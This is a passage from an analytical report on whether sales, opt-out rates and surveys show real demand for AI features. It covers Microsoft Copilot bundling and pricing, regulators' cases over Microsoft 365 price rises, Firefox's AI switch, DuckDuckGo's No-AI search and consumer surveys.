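Many of those customers were getting 20% to 40% off in April 2026, according to *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (Foley, 2026), so they paid $18 to $24 instead of $30. Thirty million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at full price, or $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion if every customer had a discount in this range. The 15 million seats reported in January were worth $5.4 billion a year at list price, while Microsoft's capital spending was $37.5 billion in that quarter alone.

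Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test of demand, which is whether people buy more at a given price than they did before. By that test, employers' demand for Copilot had not changed if Microsoft sold more seats only because it charged less. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported the same range of discounts in July as Foley had in April, while the number of seats had grown by half, which suggests that deeper discounts were not the main cause of the growth. However, the range doesn't show how many customers were getting discounts, and that number could have risen a lot.

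A new bundle makes the price of Copilot harder to see. On 1 May 2026 Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription for large organisations that costs $99 per user per month. It combines E5, the previous top tier, with Copilot, the Entra suite of identity and network security tools, and Agent 365, a system for managing AI agents (Foley, 2026, *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month*). *Microsoft Debuts $99 Frontier Subscription as AI Agent Adoption Soars* lists separate prices of $30 for Copilot, $12 for Entra and $15 for Agent 365, and reports that E7 costs 65% more than E5. E5 therefore costs about $60, and buying the four parts separately would cost $117.

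A company that wanted everything in E7 except Copilot would pay $87 for those parts separately. E7 costs only $12 more, so buying it shows only that the company valued Copilot at $12 or more per user, not at $30 or more. A company that wanted only E5 and Copilot would pay $90, and might take E7 for the security tools. By July Microsoft had sold "millions of seats" of E7. Microsoft probably counts each of them as a Copilot seat, since the bundle contains one, so they could make up a substantial part of the 10 million seats added that quarter.

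Microsoft is also moving towards charging for use. The seat covers everyday AI work, but Microsoft bills separately for the credits that agents use on longer and more complex tasks (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*). Payment by use should be better evidence of demand than a seat, because an employer that sees no benefit can stop spending immediately, and idle licences generate no usage charges. In October, Microsoft said that the number of Copilot customers using paid credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, but it did not say how many there were.

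Microsoft plans to switch usage-based billing on by default for some customers, which would weaken this evidence. It first set the date at 2 November 2026, then moved it to 1 December, and on 4 November postponed it again to between January and March 2027. The change will apply to new purchases made through resellers of Copilot Business, the licence for organisations with up to 300 seats. Millward reports a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which resellers can reduce to zero. Once the default is in place, a small firm may get its first bill for credits only because nobody changed the limit. Customers who were paying for credits before then probably made a more deliberate choice.

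Since December 2026, organisations have been able to buy Copilot without a Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026). Sales of this standalone licence could provide better evidence of how many employers want Copilot for its own sake, including those whose staff use another company's office software.

### Programmers and ChatGPT subscribers

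GitHub Copilot is a useful comparison because programmers can buy it for themselves as well as receive it from an employer. It had 4.7 million paid subscribers in January 2026, 75% more than a year earlier, but Microsoft does not report how many of them pay for it themselves.

GitHub Copilot's 50 million users made up 22% of GitHub's 225 million users in July. Office 365 for IT Pros described this as arguably a clearer sign of broad adoption than many of Microsoft's other AI figures. But GitHub Copilot had only 4.7 million paying subscribers in January, equal to about 2% of GitHub's July users. That is below the share of Microsoft 365 seats with paid Copilot. The comparison favours Microsoft 365, because all of its commercial seats belong to organisations that already pay for software, while GitHub has many free accounts, some of them held by people who rarely write code.

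GitHub Copilot's switch to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026 gives firmer evidence about programmers. In October, Microsoft said that credit consumption by its agent features had more than doubled, so people evidently kept using the agents when each task had a price. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects customers for the office product to accept this kind of pricing more slowly than programmers have.

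Standalone assistants provide the clearest evidence that people will pay for AI in general. When Microsoft reported 15 million Copilot seats, Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, compared them with the roughly 35 million paying users OpenAI had the previous summer. OpenAI attracted those users without an office suite. Foley quotes DeMichillie as concluding that "Office isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI, though he concedes that Microsoft may not have integrated Copilot well enough yet.

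Most of OpenAI's paying users were consumers spending their own money, unlike Microsoft's corporate customers. Only about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users now pay, even though all of them chose to open it. Copilot's 6.5% share of Microsoft 365 seats seems less of a failure by comparison, particularly as the people in those seats may never have shown any interest in Copilot. However, an employer's money is easier to spend than one's own, and some of Microsoft's seats came with large discounts or as part of E7.

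### A price rise that nobody refuses

In all these comparisons, the AI has its own price, even if a discount or a bundle obscures it. When a seller adds AI to a subscription and raises the price for everyone, sales figures can make demand for the AI look strong even if almost nobody wants it. An invented example shows how.

Suppose 100 people each pay $100 a year for a set of office apps that they value at $140. The seller develops an AI assistant. Ten of the subscribers value it at $60 a year, and the other 90 value it at $5.

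| What the seller does | Who pays more | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the AI separately for $60 | 10 subscribers | $600 |
| Adds the AI to everyone's plan and raises the price by $30 | 100 subscribers | $3,000 |
| Does the same, but lets everyone see and keep the old plan at $100 | 10 subscribers | $300 |
| Raises the price by $30 without any AI | 100 subscribers | $3,000 |

With the bundle, the 90 less interested subscribers pay $130 for apps and AI worth $145 to them. They would rather not pay the extra $30, but they are still $15 better off than if they cancelled, so nobody cancels. If they can see the old plan, they will choose it, because paying $100 for apps worth $140 leaves them $40 better off. The ten who like the AI get $200 of value for $130, so they choose the new plan even when they can see both.

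The apps alone are worth $140 to each subscriber, so the seller could have raised the price by $30 to $130 without adding AI and kept all 100 subscribers. The AI is worth $1,050 to all the subscribers together, so at least $1,950 of the extra $3,000 cannot be payment for it. An outsider who saw 100 people renew at $130 could not tell the popular AI bundle from a plain price rise.

The seller in this example gains from bundling because the apps were priced below what customers would pay. Adding the AI raises the highest price that everyone would pay from $140 to $145, which is worth $500, less than the $600 from selling the AI separately. The AI gives the seller a way to justify the increase. This could matter a great deal in practice, because real customers may accept a higher price for a new feature when they would resent a higher price for the same product. Real customers also value the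 apps differently, so some would leave after either kind of increase, and running the AI costs money. These complications change the amounts, but a renewal would still reflect demand for both the apps and the AI.

### Microsoft's consumer price rises

Microsoft's price rises for home users in 2024 and 2025 closely resemble the example. In Australia, the price rose 45% for the Personal plan and 29% for the Family plan. Australia was a test market, along with New Zealand, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand, according to Information Age. Subscribers saw the old plan, Classic, only while cancelling.

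The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the court filing that began the Australian regulator's suit, describes the two emails at issue. Microsoft sent the first to about 2.7 million subscribers at least 30 days before renewal, telling them the new price would apply unless they cancelled or turned off recurring billing. It listed "AI-powered features" with cloud storage and security among the benefits they would keep. The second email arrived a week before renewal. Neither the emails nor Microsoft's web pages selling the subscriptions mentioned Classic. If all 2.7 million had renewed, they would have paid A$108 million to A$162 million more a year, depending on their plans and whether they paid monthly or annually.

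The ACCC objects to customers not being able to see the old plan, which is the difference between $3,000 and $300 in the example. It does not object to the price rise itself, and its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that businesses are free to change their services and set their own prices, as The Nightly's *ACCC sues Microsoft Australia* reported. The filing also alleges that Microsoft hid Classic to increase the uptake of Copilot, "which Microsoft US knew many consumers were sceptical of". If the ACCC proves this, it would be unusually direct evidence of supply push, because it would show what Microsoft believed about demand.

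Microsoft (2025) apologised in November 2025, saying it could have been clearer about the plan without AI. It also said it had added AI "in response to the demand for advanced AI tools", but this refers to AI in general and does not show how many subscribers wanted it in Word. Microsoft offered to refund the price difference to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. The offer was not part of a settlement, according to Maddocks (2025), an Australian law firm, and the ACCC is still seeking penalties.

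The refund offer came close to a proper test of demand because the email showed both plans and their prices together. If Microsoft or the court discloses the share of people who switched, that figure would be some of the best available evidence of what home users think Copilot is worth. It would be an imperfect measure, though, because the refund made switching more attractive than usual, while anyone who ignored the email kept Copilot. Microsoft also warned that Classic might not receive new features, so some people could have stayed on the more expensive plan just to get them.

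Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) describes. The company admits that the emails did not mention Classic, but argues that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary plan for people about to leave, and so belonged on the cancellation page. Microsoft also says that subscribers expect continuing improvements, and that a support article and a blog post in January 2025 told them about Classic. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments, because the court will probably focus on what an ordinary customer would have understood from the renewal emails.

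Microsoft also says in its defence that, apart from exchange-rate adjustments, prices had not risen since the plans came to Australia in about 2013 and 2014. The apps may therefore have become underpriced. When Microsoft first announced the increase, it said the new prices reflected "the value we've added over the past decade" and the cost of future innovation. But if ten years of improvements had made Word and Excel worth A$159, Microsoft can't count the renewals as evidence of demand for Copilot.

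The Australian case was awaiting a decision when Maddocks described the defence in July 2026. A Federal Court ruling in Microsoft's favour, reported on 25 November, came in a separate case, in which a man had sued over emails he exchanged with Microsoft staff about an idea for browser security (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*). The ruling has no bearing on whether the emails about Copilot were misleading.

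The UK investigation is at an earlier stage. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened it on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. British subscribers received Copilot at no extra cost until their renewal date, then moved automatically to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026). An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it, Stanciuc reported. Microsoft said it was reviewing the regulator's concerns and would cooperate, according to PYMNTS's *UK Competition Regulator Opens Microsoft 365 Subscription Probe* (2026). The CMA is gathering evidence until December and has made no finding, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026).

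Other regulators have responded differently to the same practice. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June, saying that Microsoft appeared to have placed consumers on the more expensive plan by default. Microsoft has promised to cooperate there too. In New Zealand, the consumer group Consumer NZ complained to the Commerce Commission in January 2025. The commission sent Microsoft a letter about the company's legal obligations and decided not to investigate further, according to Gelling (2025), in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*.

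### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google made a similar change for business customers in January 2025. It had been selling Gemini as an optional add-on for Workspace, but included it in the standard business plans and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan went from $12 per user per month, or $32 with the Gemini Business add-on, to $14 with Gemini included.

Customers who had been buying Gemini saved $18, while everyone else paid $2 more for an add-on they had declined to buy. At these list prices, Google would gain revenue if fewer than one in ten seats on the plan had the add-on, because ten seats at $2 bring in as much as one at $20. The price change is therefore consistent with weak sales but does not prove them, since Google may have had other reasons, such as undercutting Microsoft's $30 price or getting more people used to Gemini.

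A small price increase across a large customer base can bring in as much revenue as a successful separate product. Office 365 for IT Pros calculated that an average increase of $2 a month across Microsoft's 450 million commercial seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Thirty million Copilot seats at the full $30 a month would bring in the same amount. Copilot sales are better evidence of demand, because Microsoft's customers had to decide whether to buy it, whereas a Workspace customer who pays $14 may want Gemini or may just want email and Docs.

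## What people switch off

When an AI feature has no separate price, customers can't refuse it by declining to buy it, but they can turn it off if there is a switch. Although people who dislike a feature have a reason to turn it off, most people leave most settings as they find them. A low opt-out rate is therefore compatible with almost any level of interest.

### Why people keep the default

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan and began enrolling them automatically unless they declined. The plan included 49% of people hired in the year before the change and 86% of those hired in the year after it, although the later group had had less time to decide. Most participants in the later group also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked,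 a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

In the second group, 86% of employees kept the plan, but this doesn't mean that they all wanted it. The first group shows that far fewer would have taken the trouble to join. People may keep a default because they put off the decision, take the default as advice, or don't know that they have a choice.

Default effects could be stronger or weaker for AI features than for pensions. Less is at stake with an AI feature, so people have less reason to look for the setting, but a feature that interrupts someone several times a day is harder to forget than a pension deduction. A high opt-out rate would be good evidence that people dislike a feature, because everyone who opted out had to act, while a low rate would be much weaker evidence that people approve of it.

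### Bounding demand with two defaults

A company can learn more by trying both defaults. Suppose it gives a writing assistant to two similar groups of users, off by default for the first and on by default for the second. Let *i* be the share of the first group who turn it on, and *o* the share of the second who turn it off. The remaining share, 1 − *i* − *o*, would keep whichever setting they were given.

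If 12% of users turn the assistant on when it is off by default, and 8% turn it off when it is on by default, the other 80% keep whichever setting the company chooses. Demand, meaning the share who would choose the assistant if they had to pick either on or off, is therefore between 12% and 92%. A company that tried only the on-by-default setting would know that 92% left the assistant on, and could easily mistake that for the share who want it.

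The calculation assumes that the groups are alike, which the company can best ensure by assigning users at random. If the first group consists of volunteers who test new software, *i* will probably be too high. The calculation also assumes that the switch is equally easy to use in both directions, and that nobody would reverse whichever setting they got, because such people would count towards both *i* and *o*.

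Users must also know about the switch for their settings to show a preference. Suppose that only half of each group know about it, and that they otherwise resemble the rest. Then 24% of the informed users would turn the assistant on and 16% would turn it off, so demand among them would lie between 24% and 84%, a narrower range than the raw figures gave.

People who follow a default don't necessarily object to it. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested this in an online experiment on organ donation, described in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, and when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. By the calculation above, 40% followed the default. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed. Nearly all the people who followed the default would apparently have said yes if asked, so the opt-out figure was much closer to what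 people wanted than the opt-in figure. The result might be quite different for a writing assistant, but the same kind of choice screen could measure it.

### Firefox's AI switch

The most useful published opt-out rate for AI features comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who became Mozilla's chief executive in December 2025, brought forward plans for a switch to turn off AI features after users complained about AI, and it arrived in Firefox 148 in February 2026. According to Dataconomy, the "Block AI enhancements" setting disables all current and future AI features and blocks prompts advertising them, and users can also turn off features individually.

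The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* reported in June that 1% of Firefox users had turned off all AI features and another 3% had turned off some. Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, gave the same figures in August and warned against reading them as "people loving AI".

Firefox has about 200 million monthly users. If the percentages apply to that total, about 2 million people turned everything off and 6 million turned off something. The Next Web inferred that most people who had demanded the switch either didn't use it or found some features worth keeping. The figures can't show this, because several thousand angry commenters could all have used the switch without visibly changing the percentage. Before the switch existed, the technology writer Anil Dash (2025) wrote that technical communities take it for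 granted that "everyone" resists AI in their tools. The figures fit better with his point, and the people who complained may have been sincere but very few.

But 1% is less striking when compared with other actions that Firefox users have to take themselves. In May 2026 Mozilla added a free VPN, which encrypts browser traffic, and by June it had 1.5 million signups. That is less than 1% of monthly users, though Mozilla may not have offered it to all of them. Most of the others probably hadn't noticed the VPN or got round to signing up, rather than decided against it, and the same could be true of people who left the AI switch alone.

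The "kill switch" also had less to switch off than its name suggests. Firefox's chatbot sidebar, which connects to services such as ChatGPT and Claude, is off until a user activates it, Dataconomy reported. Mozilla's Jake Archibald had promised that all AI features would be opt-in, according to Chipp.in. One user quoted in Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* objected that features with a kill switch are "clearly opt-out". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a feature may need the user's permission to run even though its button or prompt appears by default. For someone who had never activated the sidebar, blocking AI would mainly remove such prompts and keep out later additions. Mozilla promised in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that these choices would stay in place across updates.

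Enzor-DeMeo reported that users were more likely to disable features that felt like generative AI, and that most people found value in features like translation. Three times as many people disabled particular features as disabled everything, which suggests that more of these users objected to certain functions than to AI in general. Separate opt-out rates for the chatbot sidebar and translation would be more useful than one rate for a switch that covers both.

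The denominator of the 1% figure is also a little unclear. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that it covered both mobile and desktop, but the controls Dataconomy described in February were in the desktop browser's settings. If Mozilla counted phone users before they had the controls, the rate among people who did have them would be higher. The figures also omit anyone who disliked AI enough to leave Firefox.

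Mozilla has supplied the opt-out rate (*o*) for the switch that turns off all of Firefox's AI features, but not the opt-in rate (*i*). The bounding method therefore puts the share of users who would choose to have these features, rather than none of them, between 0% and 99%.

### Search without AI

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, lets people refuse AI more selectively. Its Search Assist feature places a short AI-written answer on the results page for roughly a quarter of searches. On the company's podcast, *Duck Tales* (2026), founder Gabriel Weinberg said users can have the answers appear often, sometimes, only when they press a button, or never. Each press of the button is a request for an AI answer, which makes it valuable evidence of demand. An on-off switch can't separate people who never want AI from people who want it only for certain questions.

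DuckDuckGo would have trouble working out how many people choose each setting. Its product manager, Ewa Sobula, said in the podcast that the company doesn't track users and has "very little information about how people interact with our search results". It relies on ratings and comments. She said Search Assist had been among the highest-rated parts of the search page, though people who had turned it off would not have been rating it.

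DuckDuckGo also runs a separate No-AI page, which it says filters AI-generated images out of image results by default and removes the other AI features completely. In a public vote the company held in January 2026, 90% of participants voted against AI. FeedBagel's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Triples After Google's AI-Focused I/O Announcements* put the number of participants at 175,354. People chose whether to take part, so even a vote this large is not necessarily representative, and TweakTown's *'AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand'* noted that DuckDuckGo's users are sceptical by nature.

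Visits to the No-AI page rose after Google announced a more AI-centred search engine on 19 May 2026. The growth figures that CyberInsider and the Thai news site Sanook (2026) reported look contradictory until one checks the dates:

| Period or date | Change in visits to the No-AI page | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, average in the first reports | up 22.7% | CyberInsider |
| 24 May, the peak in those reports | up 27.7% | CyberInsider |
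| 28 May | more than three times normal | Sanook |
| Average from 19 May to the end of the month | about 84% above normal | Sanook |

Publicity may account for part of the increase, since most of it came several days after Google's announcement, when DuckDuckGo's growth was itself becoming news. PC Gamer's *Traffic to DuckDuckGo's proudly 'No AI' search page has tripled* shows that DuckDuckGo used the tripling to promote browser extensions that make No-AI search the default. Google also helped unintentionally, since its AI Overviews had suggested the No-AI page to people searching for phrases such as "no AI", as *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported.

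People had to go out of their way to make these visits, so the visits reflect real choices. But, like Copilot's growth rates, the published figures don't include a base number, so they can't show how many people were involved. They also can't be used to calculate an opt-out rate for Google, because they don't show how many of its users left or whether the visitors came back.

Some commentators expect products without AI to become a market of their own. *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026) compares them with ad-free subscriptions and gives the example of Obsidian, a note-taking program that offers AI only through optional add-ons. A good test of the comparison would be whether people would pay extra to avoid AI, as they do to avoid advertisements. DuckDuckGo's page is free, and Microsoft's hidden Classic plan costs less than the plan with Copilot, so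 neither provides that test.

### Rates that are missing or cannot exist

Opt-out rates for Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, Gemini in Gmail or Copilot in Word would be better evidence about embedded features than Firefox's rate, since many more people have those features. If the companies have published any such rates, they have not done so prominently. Apple's would be especially interesting because users at first had to turn on Apple Intelligence, and later system updates turned it on by default. Apple could therefore have measured both *i* and *o*, although its early users were probably keener than its later ones.

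When a company doesn't publish its opt-out rate, that is weak evidence that the rate is unflattering, since a company with a very low rate would have an obvious reason to publicise it when critics accuse it of forcing AI on people. But the company may regard the number as commercially sensitive, or may not collect it, as DuckDuckGo's case shows. It may also have no clear way to count a person who disables Copilot in Word but leaves it on in Excel. Features with no off switch, such as Google's AI Overviews, have no opt-out rate to publish.

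Administrators can switch assistants off for a whole organisation, and the rate at which they do so would depend on whether it counted organisations or employees. If nine firms have 100 employees each, a tenth has 9,100, and only the largest disables an assistant, then 10% of organisations have disabled it but 91% of employees have lost access. Neither figure shows what the employees wanted, because the administrator may have acted to protect confidential data. Counts of paid seats have the same problem.

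Administrators can also lose other services if they refuse AI features. Сизов (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту* that Google told schools in November 2026 that they could disable Gemini, but would lose Google Search if they disabled Google's other AI features. DuckDuckGo promptly offered itself to schools as a replacement. A school that kept those AI features might have wanted only the search engine.

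### How design makes refusal harder

Refusing an AI feature rarely means losing something as useful as a search engine, but small inconveniences also matter when most people are only mildly interested either way. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how software interfaces create these inconveniences. Over four months from September 2024, the researchers gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 programs and apps. The examples came from their own use of software, from colleagues, friends and family, and from requests posted on the social network Mastodon. The researchers included only features that companies labelled as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI.

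They grouped the examples by strategy, then compared them with an existing classification of deceptive design patterns, meaning designs that steer people towards choices that serve the company. They found two main strategies.

Some companies give AI features space and privileges at the expense of other features. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, AI took up nearly a third of a toolbar. Pressing the space bar opened the AI assistant, while other commands needed a slash, so people could easily open it by accident. New databases came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but, unlike other fields, not delete. Adobe Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI and, after they closed it, a second message suggesting the same feature. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the list of conversations, even for people who never wrote to it. Strava, an app for tracking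 exercise, added AI comments that users couldn't turn off.

The other strategy uses words and images that make AI harder to question. Many companies mark AI features with sparkles and describe them as magic, promising something wonderful without specifying what. Qwant, a French search engine, called its AI answer a "flash" response, although it appeared long after the ordinary results. Other companies present AI as a willing assistant or colleague, with names such as Copilot and Companion. Beignon and colleagues argue that such names suggest the AI can do anything, which helps to justify putting it everywhere. They also argue that both metaphors prepare users for poor results, since users may expect to retry a magic trick or give an assistant better instructions.

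Each strategy can distort a different measurement. Accidental presses of the space bar raise the user count. A prompt that offers only "maybe later" keeps some refusals from being final, and if users can't delete a field, there are no deletions to count. If a company promotes the "on" button and buries the "off" switch, more people turn the feature on (*i* rises) and fewer turn it off (*o* falls). Both changes make demand look stronger.

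*Imposing AI* is a catalogue, so it can't show how common these designs are. The researchers say their sample is not representative, so they give no percentages. People who answer a call for examples of intrusive AI are unlikely to send in discreet ones. The study also has no comparison group of new features without AI, which software companies promote with banners and pop-ups too. Its comparisons within a single program are more convincing. For example, Notion treated its AI field differently from the other fields in the same menu.

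The researchers did not study the companies' motives or users' reactions. They regard the growth of generative AI as environmentally harmful, which influences their judgement that having it on by default is bad. Readers who disagree about the harm can still accept the examples as evidence that refusing AI often takes more effort than accepting it.

### What users can and cannot remove

Consumer groups have published instructions to reduce that effort. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, separates two kinds of refusal in its October guide, *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). Some people want to remove an AI feature, while others are happy to use it but don't want the company to train AI on their work. A count of people who changed their "AI settings" could include both groups, although only the first rejected the feature.

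The British consumer organisation Which? published Morgan's guide, *How to remove AI from your life*, on the same day. An undated American guide from Consumer Reports, *How to Turn Off AI Tools Like Gemini, Apple Intelligence, Copilot*, covers more companies. The table combines the two guides.

| What users can do | Feature | How | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it off | Apple Intelligence | One switch for everything | Consumer Reports |
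| Turn it off | Samsung's Galaxy AI | A switch for each tool, on one page | Consumer Reports |
| Turn it off | Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Separately in each app, on each device | Morgan |
| Hide or avoid it | Google's AI Overviews | Choose the "Web" tab after searching | Consumer Reports |
| Hide or avoid it | Copilot in Windows 11 Pro | Unpin its icon | Consumer Reports |
| Neither | AI writing tools in Google Docs and Slides | No switch | Consumer Reports |

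Meta AI doesn't fit any row, because Facebook users can turn off AI summaries of comments on their own posts but can't disable Meta's AI altogether. Apple offers a single switch, but according to EFF, users can't turn off Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in the same universal way.

The guides differ on how to remove Copilot from Windows 11. Morgan gives one set of steps for uninstalling the app, while Consumer Reports found this easy only in the Home edition and said that on Windows 11 Pro and Copilot+ PCs people would have to edit the system's configuration. Microsoft has changed how Copilot fits into Windows over time, which may explain the difference. These changes can also make good instructions out of date.

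Turning off an AI feature may take persistence, even when users have the option. Someone with Word, Excel and PowerPoint on a desktop and a laptop has to change six settings to turn off Copilot in all of them, and uninstalling the separate Copilot app doesn't change any of those settings. On a work computer, the setting may not appear at all. Gmail users can disable individual writing suggestions, but the broader switch that removes everything related to AI also disables the spelling and grammar checks, so people who leave it on may only want the spellchecker.

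Conor Houlihan, a support adviser at Which?, told Morgan that members ask how to remove Copilot from the Office apps far more often than they ask about removing any other AI feature. An opt-out rate could miss these members, because they wanted to remove Copilot but had not yet found the switch. Their requests don't show that Copilot is the least popular AI feature, because people have little reason to ask for help with features they can turn off themselves.

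Opt-in choices can also mislead. Recall, the Windows snapshot feature, stays off unless people turn it on while setting up a computer. Morgan warns that people can easily agree without realising what it does. The share of people who accept Recall during setup would therefore overstate *i*, just as the share who switch a feature off understates *o* when the switch is hard to find.

### The case for switching features on

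Companies can reasonably argue for turning features on by default because people can't want something they don't know about. Someone who has never seen a good summary of a long email thread has no reason to search the settings for one. People who explore settings tend to be confident with computers and may need the help least. An opt-in rate of 12% could reflect poor publicity as much as weak demand, and a company that assumed it showed weak demand might abandon a feature that most people would have liked.

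DuckDuckGo's experience gives this argument some support. Weinberg said on DuckDuckGo's podcast that users had told the company for years that they wanted the answer from a Wikipedia article, not just its opening lines. Language models made that possible. People had asked for the result without asking for AI, and few would have known to look for a setting called Search Assist. Translation in Firefox is similar, because its value becomes obvious when someone opens a page in a language they can't read.

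The argument supports showing people a feature more strongly than it supports leaving it on. A company could demonstrate a summary once, then ask whether to continue, with equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons. People would then know the feature exists, and their answers would measure demand much better than an opt-out rate. Constant questions would be tiresome, so a sensible default may be better for a small feature that is easy to ignore. The case for a default is much weaker for something like Recall, which can store sensitive information before the user understands what it does.

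Experience with a feature also complicates the bounding method. Some of the 80% in the earlier example might keep the assistant because they tried it and came to like it, and others because they never opened the settings, but the data don't distinguish the two groups. A company could separate them by giving the assistant to a random half of its users for a month and then asking everyone to choose, with no option preselected. If 35% of those who had the assistant chose it, against 20% of the rest, the month of exposure would have raised demand by 15 percentage points. If the rates were equal, the company could no longer justify the default by saying that people needed time to discover the feature.

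## What people say they want

Surveys can reach people whom opt-out rates miss, including those who never found the opt-out setting and those who have never encountered the feature. But surveys measure several different attitudes, which news reports often treat as one. Someone can, without contradiction, worry about what AI will do to society, like the idea of an AI photo editor, refuse to pay for it, and want a way to turn it off.

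### One survey, several answers

In March 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,354 US adults for the technology site ZDNET and the research firm Aberdeen. The results below come from Jikguard's *Only 8% of Americans would pay extra for AI* (2025), a repost of the ZDNET article.

| Topic of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Value of an AI assistant in photo editing | 58% very or somewhat valuable |
| Value of an AI assistant in online meetings | 52% very or somewhat valuable |
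| Using AI to answer questions | 52% would do so, but only 13% frequently |
| Using an AI assistant to manage tasks | 64% would not |
| Paying extra for AI assistant features | 8% would, 71% would not |
| Staying with a product whose AI can't be turned off | 31% would leave, 38% might |

Most Americans say they value AI features, but hardly any say they would pay for them, and nearly a third say they would reject them. Photo editing ranked highest for value, yet it was among the functions people were least likely to say they would use. They may value it but need it only occasionally, or they may have meant that it would be valuable to someone else.

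Only 6% said they would stop using a product because it offered an assistant to manage tasks, but 31% said they would stop if they couldn't turn AI assistants off. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people seem to mind the lack of an off switch more than the feature itself. The 31% probably overstates how many would leave, because it is easier to say so in a survey than to learn a new office program.

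Comparisons between surveys need the same care, because the questions can differ. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* concluded that resistance to paying was growing. It compared the 71% who refused to pay for AI assistants in products generally with the 45% of adults who had refused in a YouGov survey about smartphones the previous September.

### How wording changes the level of worry

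General worry about AI is the weakest guide to demand for a feature, and how much of it surveys find depends heavily on the answer choices. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 31% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and 23% for the better. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm.

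Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a month. In Pew's survey, 46% answered "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". Only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, apparently because they had no middle answer to choose. Among people who took a side, 57% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's, so the two surveys nearly agree.

Worry seems to be rising. Quinnipiac's figure was 44% in April 2025, and another Pew survey, reported by the research firm SSRS, found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. A survey limited to users can give a very different impression. Microsoft (2025) reported that relief was at first the most common emotion among people using AI to make decisions. People who had tried AI and disliked it were presumably less likely to be in that group.

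### Phones and other devices

For several years, the technology site CNET has asked US smartphone owners what would motivate them to upgrade. The table combines figures from MacTech (2025), EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay* and MacRumors' *Few Smartphone Owners Care About Foldables or AI, Survey Suggests* (2026). YouGov surveyed 2,407 people for the 2026 round.

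| Reason to upgrade | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | – | 62% | 55% |
| Longer battery life | 61% | 54% | 52% |
| More storage | 46% | 39% | 38% |
| Camera | 38% | 30% | 27% |
| AI features | 18% | 11% | 12% |

AI fell by seven points between 2024 and 2025, but battery life and storage fell by the same amount, and the camera fell by eight. Price led in 2025 but was not among the top three reasons in 2024, so CNET may have added it to the list and drawn answers away from the other reasons. Relative to its 2024 share, AI still fell far more than battery life. AI's one-point rise in 2026 is too small to mean anything.

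These figures show that few people buy a phone for its AI features, but they don't measure whether people want those features on the phones they already have. Many AI features arrive in a software update, so people who want them don't need to upgrade. CNET's question about paying for AI features is a tougher test of interest. In 2025, 3% of smartphone owners said they would pay extra for them, down from 6% the previous September.

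Interest looks much higher when the question doesn't involve a purchase. *Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don’t Want It* (2026), from the market research firm Circana, reports that 86% of US adults knew about AI in devices, and that 35% of this group were not interested in having it. The title emphasizes that minority, but the other 65% wanted AI features on at least one type of device, most often a phone.

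Nearly two thirds of the uninterested people said their devices already did what they needed, and 59% mentioned privacy. Only 15% said AI sounded complicated. These answers count against the argument that people mainly need help discovering these features, though someone who has never tried a feature may be wrong about not needing it.

### What people say they pay

Researchers can compare survey answers about paying for AI with payment records. Parks Associates, a market research firm, surveyed 8,000 people and found that 15% of US households with internet access reported paying for some kind of AI application, according to Telecompetitor's *Though 15% of Households Pay for AI*. The Bank of America Institute, which studies the bank's customer transactions, found that only about 3% of households were paying in February 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

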